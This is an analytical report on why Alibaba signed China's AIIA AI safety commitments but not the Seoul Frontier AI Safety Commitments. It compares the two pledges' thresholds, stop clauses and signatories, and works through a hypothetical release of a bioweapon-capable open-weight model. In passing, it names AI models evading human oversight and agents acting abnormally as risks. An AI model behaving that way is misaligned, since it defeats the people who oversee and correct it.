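# Why Alibaba signed China's AI safety commitments but not the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

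## What has Alibaba signed, and what has it left unsigned?

Alibaba Group is a Chinese technology company based in Hangzhou. It started in 1999 as an online marketplace, and online retail is still its main business. Its subsidiary Alibaba Cloud rents computing power and software to other firms and built Qwen, a family of AI models first released in 2023. Many Qwen models have open weights, meaning Alibaba publishes the parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so anyone can run or alter the models outside Alibaba's control. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, a Carnegie Endowment article, Singer (2025) judged Qwen 2.5 arguably world-class and noted that it beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a range of benchmarks.

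Alibaba signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, which a Chinese industry alliance (AIIA) released in December 2024 (the AIIA commitments). It did not sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 (the Seoul commitments). Zhipu AI, a much smaller Beijing start-up that sells language models to businesses, signed both. Alibaba has not explained its reasons in any known public statement, so any explanation is an inference from what the company and others around it did.

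### The terms and the institutions

Both pledges are voluntary public commitments that no regulator enforces, so a company that breaks one risks little besides its reputation.

The Seoul commitments concern frontier models, general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. They address severe risks, meaning possible large-scale harm from such models. The law firm Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* gives examples from a statement that ministers agreed at the same summit: a model might help someone acquire chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight. Each company on the Seoul list promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it will assess and respond to severe risks. A framework depends on thresholds, levels of risk or capability that the developer sets in advance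 and beyond which it must act or stop. Both pledges use the term red-teaming, which means testing a model by deliberately trying to make it cause harm or break its rules.

The domestic pledge that Alibaba signed came from the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body with close ties to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). MIIT guides the alliance and oversees the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank that runs the alliance's secretariat. Yu Xiaohui heads CAICT and is also the AIIA's secretary-general, according to the Chinese security news site Secrss' *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). CAICT also belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of Chinese institutions launched in February 2025 as a counterpart to other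 countries' AI safety institutes.

### The record from 2023 to 2025

The UK hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), includes Alibaba and Tencent but no other Chinese companies, not even Zhipu. The government last updated the list on 31 October, before the summit opened, so it is good evidence that Alibaba accepted a place and slightly weaker evidence that it attended. China's government was also on the list, and it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement that states agreed at the summit.

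The Seoul commitments followed six months later, on 21 May 2024. The UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists 16 signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google (with Google DeepMind), IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu. G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are from the United Arab Emirates, and Naver and Samsung are from South Korea. Zhipu was the only Chinese company.

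Fourteen of the 16 Seoul signatories had also been on the Bletchley list, counting Amazon's cloud business as Amazon. The other two were G42 and Zhipu. Zhipu was the only Chinese signatory, and the two Chinese companies on the Bletchley list, including Alibaba, did not sign. This may not mean much, since many other Bletchley companies, including Nvidia, Stability AI and Aleph Alpha, did not sign in Seoul either. But Alibaba's place on the Bletchley list does mean that the British organisers already knew the company, and that it had been willing to appear at a Western summit about the dangers of AI.

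Singer reports that the creators of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, because they saw that a pledge without China's developers would be worth much less. He doesn't name the companies. It would be surprising if the organisers had passed over Alibaba, given its size and its place at Bletchley, but that is a guess. Even if they did approach Alibaba, no one has documented that it declined. It might have refused outright, let the matter drop, or run out of time to get internal approval.

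Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, the AI researcher Yi Zeng, and Brian Tse, head of the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, all welcomed the Seoul commitments in the UK government press release. But Freshfields notes that China did not join the 27 countries and the EU in agreeing the ministers' statement on severe risks at the end of the summit.

The domestic pledge followed in December 2024. An English text with the names of the first 17 signatories is in AGORA, an American archive of AI policy documents, under the title *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024). The archive gives legal names, some in eccentric translation ("Beijing DeepQuest" is DeepSeek). Under their more familiar names the 17 are:

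- the large internet and hardware groups Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei, together with ByteDance, which signed through its cloud business Volcano Engine;
- the model developers DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI;
- the older AI firms SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and Fourth Paradigm;
- the security company 360, and Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate;
- two state telecoms operators, China Mobile and the AI subsidiary of China Telecom.

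Alibaba signed as Alibaba (China) Co., Ltd., and its affiliate Ant signed separately. Of the 17 companies, only Zhipu was on the Seoul list at that point.

On 7 February 2025, three days before the next summit opened in Paris, the UK government added more organisations to its official page for the Seoul pledge, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic AI, and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI. This brought the list to 20 names, three of them Chinese. The page shows no later update.

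This is the most telling date in the chronology. If the Seoul list had closed in May 2024, Alibaba's absence might have come down to a short deadline or a missed email. It did not close. By February 2025 Alibaba had already put its name to a safety pledge at home, and MiniMax and 01.AI had signed that same pledge two months before they joined the Seoul list, so signing the one plainly did not rule out the other. The possibility was also public knowledge, since Singer had written in late January that more Chinese firms might sign in time for Paris. Alibaba even had money in companies that took the step: MLex lists it among the backers of MiniMax, and Alibaba companies among those of Zhipu. (An investor's stake does not make the investor a party to the promise, of course.)

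It was also much harder in February 2025 than in May 2024 to argue that Alibaba was not quite at the frontier. Alibaba released Qwen 2.5, the model that Singer praised, in September 2024, after the Seoul summit.

It is unclear whether the British government invited the four newcomers or they applied. The UK technology ministry did not answer MLex's requests for comment. The reopening shows that Chinese companies could join late, but not whether anyone offered Alibaba the chance.

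On 26 July 2025, at a conference session in Shanghai organised by CnAISDA, CAICT and several partner institutions released the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework (the 2025 framework). According to Secrss, it builds on the AIIA commitments and adds material on international cooperation and frontier AI risks, which is closer to what the Seoul commitments cover.

### Is Alibaba the exception, or Zhipu?

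The lists for the main Chinese developers show a fairly clear pattern when compared side by side. Moonshot, the only company here not yet mentioned, is a start-up whose backers include Alibaba.

| Developer | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments (first signatories, December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | No | Yes |
| Tencent | No | Yes |
| Baidu | No | Yes |
| Huawei | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | No | Yes |
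| Zhipu | Yes, May 2024 | Yes |
| MiniMax | Yes, February 2025 | Yes |
| 01.AI | Yes, February 2025 | Yes |
| Moonshot | No | No |

In May 2024, Zhipu was the only large Chinese developer to sign the Seoul commitments. Alibaba and the others did not. Zhipu has not been the only Chinese signatory since February 2025, but still only three of these nine developers have signed, and only three of the 17 first signatories of the AIIA commitments.

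All three are young companies whose main business is AI models, and none of the big diversified groups joined them. Size cannot fully explain who signed, because DeepSeek and Moonshot are also young model developers and did not sign.

Tencent, Baidu and Huawei made the same choice as Alibaba, so an explanation based on something specific to Alibaba, such as its cloud business or its open-weight strategy, would also need to account for theirs. Three other Chinese companies did sign the Seoul commitments, which rules out a blanket ban by Beijing and makes it hard to explain Alibaba's choice by anything that applies to every Chinese company.

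### Alibaba and other international instruments

Perhaps Alibaba does not sign foreign pledges. Its record elsewhere is consistent with that, but some cases are stronger evidence than others, mainly because it is often unclear whether Alibaba was asked to sign.

The clearest case is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but a developer that signs and follows it can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, plus xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety and security. Neither Alibaba nor any other developer in the table above is on the list. Alibaba did not need an invitation, because any provider of a general-purpose model may sign by emailing a completed form to the Commission.

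Even so, Alibaba has made no known announcement that it would not sign the code. Meta publicly refused to sign, as Kroet (2025) noted in a Euronews report on the first 26 signatories. Alibaba has not signed, and it is not known whether it considered and rejected the code.

Alibaba is also not among the listed signatories of a second EU code, on labelling AI-generated content. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026, and the European Commission (2026) later listed 266. Lenovo, the Chinese computer maker, signed both sections of the code, so a Chinese company can evidently sign a European code when it sees a reason to. The comparison is limited because Lenovo sells many computers in Europe and is not a typical AI developer.

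The summit India hosted in February 2026 produced another company pledge, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. *The Big Picture*, from the consultancy The Asia Group, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and four Indian developers among the participants. The list, which may be incomplete, includes no Chinese companies. India's government had formally invited China's to the summit, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India Invites China to Participate in AI Impact Summit*, but it is not known whether India approached Chinese companies about the pledge.

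The gap also has a mundane explanation, which is that the summit fell in the week of Chinese New Year. TIME described China as all but absent from it, though Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that China's government did endorse the separate declaration between states. In any case, the companies promised to study how people use AI in practice and to improve the testing of AI systems across languages and cultures. These promises did not address severe risk, so Alibaba's absence is weak evidence of its attitude to the terms agreed in Seoul.

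The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safety of the most advanced models, has members rather than signatories. Its *Membership* page listed six in June 2025, all American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Alibaba was not among them, and neither were ten of the 16 original Seoul signatories. The membership criteria do not exclude Chinese companies by nationality. An applicant must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks to public safety, disclose its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, and support the forum financially for at least three years. It must also show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. These requirements are close to what Seoul signatories promise, so a company that was reluctant to sign in Seoul would probably be reluctant to join the forum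 too. It is not known whether Alibaba ever applied or whether the forum ever approached it.

Alibaba does take part in other kinds of international bodies. China Daily's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) names Alibaba Group as one of six founders of the World Internet Conference, which became an international organisation in July 2022 and is based in Beijing. The others were Tencent, the research institute Zhijiang Lab, the GSMA (the global association of mobile operators) and two Chinese internet bodies, one for network emergencies and one for domain names.

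Alibaba has contributed to the conference's programme on AI safety. Two Alibaba Cloud employees, Wang Xingguang and Zhang Rong, are listed as contributors to *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity*, a report by Zeng, Wang and colleagues that argues for a global system of AI safety centred on the United Nations. Yi Zeng, who had welcomed the Seoul commitments, led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, and staff from CAICT, Tencent and MiniMax also contributed. So Alibaba does take part in international discussion of AI risk, at least when a body in Beijing convenes it. But some of the listed contributors only supplied comments, and listing two employees does not commit the company to anything.

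## What does each pledge require?

The pledges differ most over what a company must do when its own tests show that a model is dangerous. Seoul signatories promise to say in advance how much risk would be too much, and to hold back any model they cannot bring under that limit. AIIA signatories promise to run a safety team, test their models and manage the risks they find, but they do not promise to hold any model back. The pledges are fairly similar on most other points, and the AIIA pledge requires more on a few.

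### The Seoul commitments

The UK government's text has a preamble and eight numbered paragraphs grouped under three outcomes: companies manage the risks of their models, are accountable for doing so, and are open about it with outsiders. The commitments apply only to frontier models, so a developer whose best model is well behind the leading models has no obligations under them. No outside body decides whether a model counts as frontier, so in practice the developer decides.

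Most of the substance comes under the first outcome, in paragraphs I to V. Paragraph I deals with risk assessment. Companies must assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before they deploy it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They have to consider what the model can do, the setting in which people will use it, and how well their safeguards hold up against foreseeable use and misuse. They should also take account of tests by independent evaluators and by their own governments, again as appropriate. (The phrase recurs throughout the commitments and leaves companies a good deal of room.)

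Paragraph II requires each company to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and to check whether its models have reached them and how close they are. A threshold can be based on what a model can do, an estimate of the risk, the safeguards in place or the setting of use. For instance, a company might decide not to tolerate a model that lets someone without specialist training produce a dangerous pathogen. It must be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. The company must also explain how it chose its thresholds and give specific examples of situations it would consider intolerable.

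Companies should define these thresholds themselves, with input from "trusted actors", which can include their home governments, and should keep them in line with international agreements that those governments have joined. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters, which for Alibaba would be China. Signing would therefore not have given the British or South Korean government a formal say in Alibaba's thresholds.

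The thresholds do not have to match across companies, either. Yi Zeng said in the UK government's press release that they would need to be interoperable, but signatories did not promise this. One company could set a cautious limit on how much its models may help with weapons and another a lax one, and both would meet the commitments.

Paragraph III requires companies to explain how they will keep risks below their thresholds by finding and applying mitigations, such as changes to a model's behaviour and strong security for unreleased weights. Paragraph IV requires them to set out in advance what they will do if a model reaches a threshold anyway. They may continue developing and deploying the model only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no mitigation can achieve that, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

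This stop clause is the most demanding part of either pledge. It covers development as well as release, so a company could not comply by withholding a model while continuing to train it in-house. But the company chooses the threshold and judges whether the model has crossed it. In the same press release, the Canadian AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models and said that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it.

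Paragraph V is a general promise to keep getting better at meeting the earlier commitments and to contribute to international standards and the science of risk assessment.

The second outcome has one paragraph, VI, which says companies must assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to carry out the first five paragraphs. The third outcome is transparency. Under paragraph VII, companies tell the public how they are implementing the commitments, unless doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. They should still share the withheld details with trusted actors, including their home governments, as appropriate. Under paragraph VIII, they explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models and frameworks, so a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

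The only deadline is in the preamble, which required companies to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the Paris summit of February 2025. Companies that already had a framework did not need to write another. The UK government's note on the later additions to the list mentions no new deadline, so on a literal reading the four companies that joined three days before the summit had only those three days to publish. Companies may change their approach as the science develops, even if that weakens their framework, provided they announce the change and give their reasons.

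The preamble also lists eight current best practices that signatories say they will follow:

- red-teaming by their own staff and by outsiders, aimed at severe and novel threats;
- working toward sharing information;
- protecting unreleased weights against hackers and disloyal staff;
- encouraging outsiders to find and report flaws;
- helping users to recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- reporting what a model can do, where it falls short, and which uses suit it;
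- research on risks to society;
- using frontier AI to help with the world's greatest challenges.

These are looser than the numbered paragraphs, since a company can make some effort on each without committing to any particular result.

The Seoul commitments do not list the severe risks they cover, so each company has to decide for itself which risks are severe enough to need a threshold. The ministers' statement gives examples, but it is separate from the pledge that companies signed.

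### The AIIA commitments

The domestic pledge applies to AI models in general, so its signatories cannot avoid it by arguing that they are behind the frontier. Its six commitments read like a checklist for a corporate security department. This may be partly because the Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) in the pledge's title means both "safety" and "security", and the pledge covers both without separating them.

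Under the first commitment in AGORA's English text, a company names a leader responsible for AI safety, sets up specialised teams to assess risks, manages risk from development through to deployment, and defines "realistic safety risk baselines". A safety baseline is the minimum level of safety that each signatory sets for itself, and is the nearest equivalent to a Seoul threshold. The Chinese wording, which Secrss reproduces from the 2025 version, is closer to "baselines that fit actual needs". Signatories do not have to publish their baselines or include any particular risk in them, and they do not promise any specific action when a model falls short.

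A clause in the same commitment requires companies to take "appropriate" safety measures when they release models openly. The Seoul commitments have no equivalent, and their provisions on securing weights apply only to unreleased models. So only the domestic pledge addresses open-weight releases like Alibaba's, but the clause is half a sentence long and leaves the choice of measures to the company.

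The second commitment requires companies to have dedicated specialists red-team their models before releasing or updating them. This duty is quite broad because it covers updates, and developers update their models often. For large models, companies give priority to testing general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law, where businesses will use the models. Companies may also test whether a model helps with weapons, but the commitment does not require this or the use of outside testers.

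The third and fourth commitments are more detailed than any comparable Seoul commitment. Companies must guard against data poisoning, in which someone plants false or malicious material in a model's training data. They must encrypt operational data, restrict access to it, and stop models from revealing business secrets or users' private information. They must also monitor the hardware and software their systems run on, and regularly run penetration tests, which are simulated break-ins to find weaknesses. For incidents, they need emergency procedures, clear lines of responsibility and a plan for improvement afterwards.

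The fifth commitment covers transparency. Companies pledge to disclose their safety measures, state a model's capabilities, areas of application and limits, and inform the public of potential risks through model documentation or service agreements. The commitment sets no deadline. CAICT later asked signatories to send it details of their work by 15 March 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), but this request was not a term of the pledge.

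The sixth commitment is the only one explicitly about the frontier, and it is mainly about research. Companies promise to study the risks of new applications, in particular agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and embodied AI (systems that control robots and other machines), and to share their findings with the public. The pledge lists bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" as possible problems. A company keeps the commitment if it researches a danger and publishes the results, regardless of what it then does with its own models.

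Nothing stops a company from using its safety baseline as a red line, and CAICT has recommended something similar. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026), a research report on AI safety governance, advises developers to set criteria for how much frontier risk they will accept, and gives OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as the example. According to CAICT, OpenAI grades four kinds of danger, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and deploys only models that it rates at medium risk or below. In separate advice about basic safety goals, CAICT gives Alibaba as the example, for its compliance rules on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property.

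This advice came out a year after the pledge, so we cannot infer from it what companies thought they were signing. It does show that the body behind the domestic pledge does not object in principle to developers setting limits on frontier risks.

### What changed in July 2025

The 2025 framework left the first five commitments unchanged, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) noted, apart from small differences in the English wording. It revised the sixth and added a seventh.

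Under the new sixth commitment, companies agree to strengthen their assessment of how people might abuse AI systems in frontier fields, and to prevent potential abuse in "high-risk scenarios". This is a step toward the Seoul commitments because it covers preventing harm as well as studying it. The framework does not define a high-risk scenario, but Concordia AI reports that CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned at the launch about the misuse of advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. So the people promoting the framework had these dangers in mind, although the commitments do not mention them.

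The revision also removed references to agents, embodied AI, bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements". That last phrase was vague, but it was the closest the domestic pledge came to mentioning a loss of human control. The new version is stronger on misuse by people but weaker on AI systems that misbehave on their own.

On 4 November 2026, 20 organisations, including CAICT, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent, launched a separate convention on the development of AI agents. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026), it provides for risk assessment, monitoring and an automatic cut-off when an agent behaves abnormally. The cut-off interrupts an agent that is already running, but does not commit a developer to withhold a dangerous model.

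In the seventh commitment, on international cooperation, companies promise to take part in global discussions of AI safety and share their experience of identifying and reducing risks. They also promise public education and skills training to narrow the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't. A company can do all this without joining any foreign pledge.

It isn't clear that Alibaba has accepted either change. The framework's preamble presents it as an initiative of CnAISDA's members, and the founding members that Concordia AI lists are universities, laboratories and think tanks, not companies like Alibaba. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) described the July release as a second round of commitments, without DeepSeek. A reader objected in the comments that the release was a plan for future work, so companies had not signed it yet.

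CAICT's later account fits the reader's version somewhat better. CAICT counts 22 companies as signatories of the December 2024 pledge and says 18 had reported on its six commitments, but it lists no signatories for the framework. But when CAICT released the framework, it said it would work with "signatory companies" to implement it. The safest reading is that Alibaba has definitely accepted the original six commitments and may or may not have accepted the additions.

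### The pledges compared

| Duty | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments, with changes in the 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Frontier models only | AI models in general |
| Who sets the limit | The company, with outside input "as appropriate" | The company |
| What the limit must contain | Testable thresholds for severe risks, with reasons and examples | "Realistic" baselines, with no required content |
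| Duty to stop | Yes, if mitigations cannot keep the risk below the threshold | None |
| Testing before release | Risk assessment, plus red-teaming by staff and outsiders | Red-teaming by specialists before a release or update |
| What the company must publish | A safety framework, how it carries out the framework, and each model's abilities and limits | Safety measures, each model's abilities, limits and potential risks, and research findings |
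| Deadline | Framework due by the Paris summit, February 2025 | None |
| Open weights | No clause | "Appropriate" safety measures |
| Data and infrastructure | Security for unreleased weights | Detailed duties on data, access, monitoring and incidents |
| Risks named | "Severe risks", with no list | Data poisoning, leaks, bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements"; the 2025 framework drops the last three and adds misuse in high-risk scenarios |
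| International cooperation | Work toward sharing information; contribute to standards and science | None in 2024; the 2025 framework adds a seventh commitment |

The texts of the two pledges mostly support the conclusions Singer reached in January 2025. He concluded that they used similar and sometimes identical language, and that Seoul had probably inspired the Chinese one directly. He also found that only Seoul centred on red lines, while the AIIA commitments went further on data and infrastructure and included a line on open source.

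The two pledges resemble each other unevenly, and most of the close matches are with the list of best practices in Seoul's preamble. Both sets of signatories promise red-teaming and reports on what a model can do, where it applies and what its limits are. They also promise, in nearly the same words, to put AI to work on society's great challenges. Among Seoul's numbered paragraphs, those on lifecycle risk assessment and internal responsibility have clear counterparts in the first AIIA commitment. Those on thresholds and stopping, which set out Seoul's distinctive mechanism, have none. If the drafters in Beijing did work from the Seoul text, they left out that mechanism while keeping the general good practice.

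The original domestic pledge is in Chinese, and a translator who knew the Seoul text could easily have made the two sound more alike. The English version of the 2025 framework seems written for foreign readers. It describes self-discipline as essential to winning the trust of "the international community", while the Chinese refers only to the trust of society (社会信任). But the parallels do not depend only on translation, because the Chinese passage on transparency also covers a model's functions, fields of use and limitations.

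Only the Seoul signatories promise to use red-teaming to identify severe threats, although Singer writes that both pledges contain this promise. AIIA signatories promise red-teaming in general and single out ordinary commercial and public fields such as finance and education. A company that tested only for wrong medical advice and leaked customer data would be doing roughly what the second AIIA commitment describes.

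It is fair to say that Seoul has red lines and the AIIA commitments don't, although neither pledge uses the phrase. Beth Barnes, who founded the AI testing organisation METR, used it for Seoul's thresholds when she welcomed the commitments in the UK government's press release. It fits because a company promises to stop at those thresholds, which is a stronger commitment than a safety baseline. AIIA signatories have not promised to define any threshold for severe risks. Concordia AI therefore understates the difference when it says, more mildly than Singer, that Seoul places greater emphasis on defining critical risk thresholds.

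Singer suggests that the drafters may have left out red lines because they would have looked too restrictive when China's government wanted to show that it was embracing AI. This is a guess, and it does not establish that Alibaba or any other company objected to red lines.

In one sentence of its January 2026 report, CAICT says that the Seoul signatories promised to complete designated tests before release. The Seoul commitments do not designate any tests, and CAICT omits both the thresholds and the promise to stop. The sentence is part of a quick survey of industry efforts, so it may just be a loose summary.

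### A hypothetical release

The difference between the pledges is clearest when something goes wrong. Suppose a Chinese company has trained a frontier model and plans to publish the weights. Shortly before release, its testers find that the model seems to give useful help with making a biological weapon. This example is hypothetical and isn't based on any Alibaba model.

Open weights make the problem harder. Once the company has published them, it can no longer block dangerous requests, watch for suspicious users or withdraw the model, and anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards. CAICT warns in its report that open models are easier to misuse and that simple safeguards are hard to add to them afterwards.

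If the company has signed the Seoul commitments, it should proceed as follows.

1. It assesses the finding in light of the planned release. Since it must consider foreseeable misuse and the effectiveness of its safeguards, it cannot simply point out that the model usually refuses such requests. It has to ask what happens when someone strips the refusals out.
2. It compares the result with the threshold in its published framework. The Seoul commitments do not specifically require a threshold for biological weapons. But a company that had none would struggle to say that it had dealt with severe risks, particularly as China is a party to the Biological Weapons Convention and thresholds should align with such agreements.
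3. If the model is below the threshold, the company may publish the weights. If the model has reached it, the company follows the process it laid down in advance and looks for mitigations. It might retrain the model without the dangerous material, for instance, and then test it again.
4. If nothing makes an open release safe enough, the company must not publish the weights. It could still offer the model through its own servers, provided that the controls available there keep the risk below the threshold.
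5. If no form of release meets that condition, the company does not deploy the model at all. If the risk would remain above the threshold even in-house, it also stops developing it.
6. It reports publicly on how it has applied its framework. It may withhold details that would help someone build a weapon, and should share them with trusted actors such as its home government, as appropriate.

If the company has signed only the AIIA commitments, its duties are less definite from the start, because those commitments did not require it to run the test that revealed the problem.

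1. The company's safety team assesses the finding under its own procedures for identifying and responding to risks.
2. The team checks the model against the company's safety baseline. The baseline may cover biological weapons, in which case the company has something to go on, or it may not.
3. The company takes appropriate measures for an open release. It could remove the dangerous knowledge or cancel the release. It could also train the model to refuse and add a licence that forbids weapons work, then decide that this was enough. The pledge gives no standard for telling an adequate measure from an inadequate one.
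4. It may then publish the weights. Even if the model falls below the company's own baseline, the company has not promised to withhold it.
5. It informs the public of potential risks, for example in the documentation that accompanies the model. Unlike Seoul, the pledge has no explicit exception for information that would itself increase the danger, though a sensible company would presumably describe the risk in general terms.

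If the 2025 framework applies to the company, it would strengthen the case against release. Helping someone make a biological weapon is surely abuse in a high-risk scenario, which the company would have promised to prevent. A critic could fairly say that publishing the weights broke that promise. The company could reply that it had taken preventive measures and judged them sufficient, and the pledge contains no threshold that would settle the argument.

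This analysis covers only the pledges. Chinese law imposes separate duties, and a company could also cancel the release out of caution or because an official told it to.

The Seoul commitments do not guarantee a better outcome either. A company could set its threshold very high, at a model that can guide a complete novice through every stage of making a weapon, find that its own model falls short, and publish the weights without breaking its promise. Outsiders could at least read the threshold beforehand and object that it was too high. Under the AIIA commitments, they might never learn where the company had set its baseline.

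## Why did Zhipu sign in Seoul, and what followed?

Neither Zhipu nor the organisers of the Seoul summit are known to have explained how the company came to sign. The most likely explanation is that a start-up had much to gain from appearing beside Google and OpenAI and little to lose, though its chief executive may also have believed in the cause. Zhipu's main promise was to publish a safety framework, but it still had not done so in June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline. MiniMax and 01.AI, which signed later, are not known to have published one either.

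### Zhipu in May 2024

Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Zhipu in 2019, according to CAISI, the US government centre that evaluates AI models. The company, now also called Z.ai, has released language models under the name GLM since March 2021. Singer ranks it third by market share among Chinese firms that provide language models to businesses.

Zhipu was much smaller than its investors. Besides Alibaba, they included Tencent, Xiaomi and the delivery company Meituan, according to The Hindu's report on the Seoul announcement. There is no evidence that Alibaba or Tencent encouraged Zhipu to sign or tried to stop it.

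Zhipu's ties to Tsinghua University may have made it more likely to sign. Elmgren and colleagues describe Tsinghua as a leading producer of safety research in China and the home of important centres for AI safety and governance. A company with roots there would have been more familiar with the ideas behind the Seoul commitments than most Chinese companies were. But many Chinese AI companies have ties to Tsinghua, so this can explain only a small part of Zhipu's decision.

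The closest thing to an explanation from Zhipu is a short statement by its chief executive, Zhang Peng, in the UK government press release. Zhang said that artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually taken to mean AI that matches people across most intellectual work) could transform many parts of life, and that developers had a responsibility to align such systems with human values. He did not mention thresholds, safety frameworks or the promise to withhold a dangerous model. Reid Hoffman of Inflection AI did mention a framework in the same release, saying he looked forward to discussing his company's in France. Zhang's statement would have suited almost any safety pledge, so it doesn't show how Zhipu understood the terms of this one.

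Later evidence suggests that Zhang does take the subject seriously. In October 2025 he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, organised the statement. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on their safety practices, and Zhipu is the only one whose chief executive signed the statement.

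The same index describes Alibaba's leaders as rarely discussing extreme risks in public. This difference between the two companies is unrelated to their size or business. Still, Zhang signed the statement 17 months after Seoul, so it is only indirect evidence of what he thought in May 2024. And according to the institute, his company's own publicity does not discuss extreme risks at all.

### What could a start-up gain or lose?

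Zhipu gained publicity immediately. The British press release named it and the Technology Innovation Institute in its second paragraph, before any American company. The South China Morning Post put it in a headline, *China’s Zhipu AI joins 15 tech firms including Google, Microsoft* (2024). Being named alongside such firms was useful to Zhipu, which was five years old and sold mainly to Chinese businesses.

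The organisers also had a reason to want Zhipu's signature. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, presented better representation across the globe as one of the agreement's achievements. The first Chinese signatory supported that claim much more than another American one would have. Zhipu could therefore get more attention for signing than a company of its size normally would.

Alibaba had less to gain from international exposure because foreign governments and customers already knew it, and it had already accepted a place at the Bletchley summit. Signing might still have improved its reputation for safety.

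It is harder to say which company had more to lose by signing. On paper, the stop clause was more dangerous for Zhipu, because it would have had to give up its main product if it could not make a model safe, and it had no income from online shops as Alibaba did. In practice, Zhipu could choose its own thresholds and no regulator would enforce them, so it mostly risked damage to its reputation later. A small company attracts less scrutiny when it breaks a promise, and it has fewer other businesses that a political or commercial dispute could damage.

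Zhipu also signed without its government taking part. According to The Hindu, a South Korean official said that China would not join the leaders' virtual session on 21 May, the day of the company announcement, but was expected at the ministers' meeting the next day. *AI safety, innovation highlighted at Seoul meeting* (Yang, 2024), in the state-run China Daily, reported the new commitments by countries and companies in neutral terms. This is weak evidence that officials were relaxed about the summit, and it does not show whether anyone at Zhipu had asked them beforehand.

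### MiniMax and 01.AI

The two Chinese companies that joined in February 2025 looked more like Zhipu than like Alibaba. MLex describes MiniMax as a developer of chatbots that play characters and of multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. 01.AI specialised in open-source language models. Its founder, the Taiwanese investor Kai-Fu Lee, had been an executive at both Google and Microsoft, so he had little need for the UK government to introduce him to the American industry.

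Neither company is known to have stated its reasons. Both could hope for attention, though probably less than Zhipu had received, because they were not the first Chinese companies to sign and they joined on the same day as Nvidia. But signing three days before the Paris summit allowed them to appear there as participants in an international effort.

The two start-ups that followed Zhipu also knew more than Zhipu had in 2024, because they had more than eight months to see what happened to a Chinese company that signed. If Beijing had punished Zhipu or made its displeasure clear to the industry, they probably would not have signed. However, they could not have counted on much goodwill from Washington, because the United States had put Zhipu on a trade blacklist three weeks before they signed.

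### Has any Chinese signatory published a safety framework?

Elmgren and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. They added that compliance elsewhere was patchy too. For Zhipu, the best later evidence is the Future of Life Institute's index, which used material gathered up to 3 June 2026. The institute lists Zhipu as a signatory whose framework "is not published". (It gives the same description of Mistral, the French signatory.)

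In 2026, Zhipu itself told the Future of Life Institute, which surveys companies about their safety practices, that it had not yet published an official safety framework. But a year earlier, in survey responses released in July 2025, Zhipu had said that its framework was published and that it was implementing it (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

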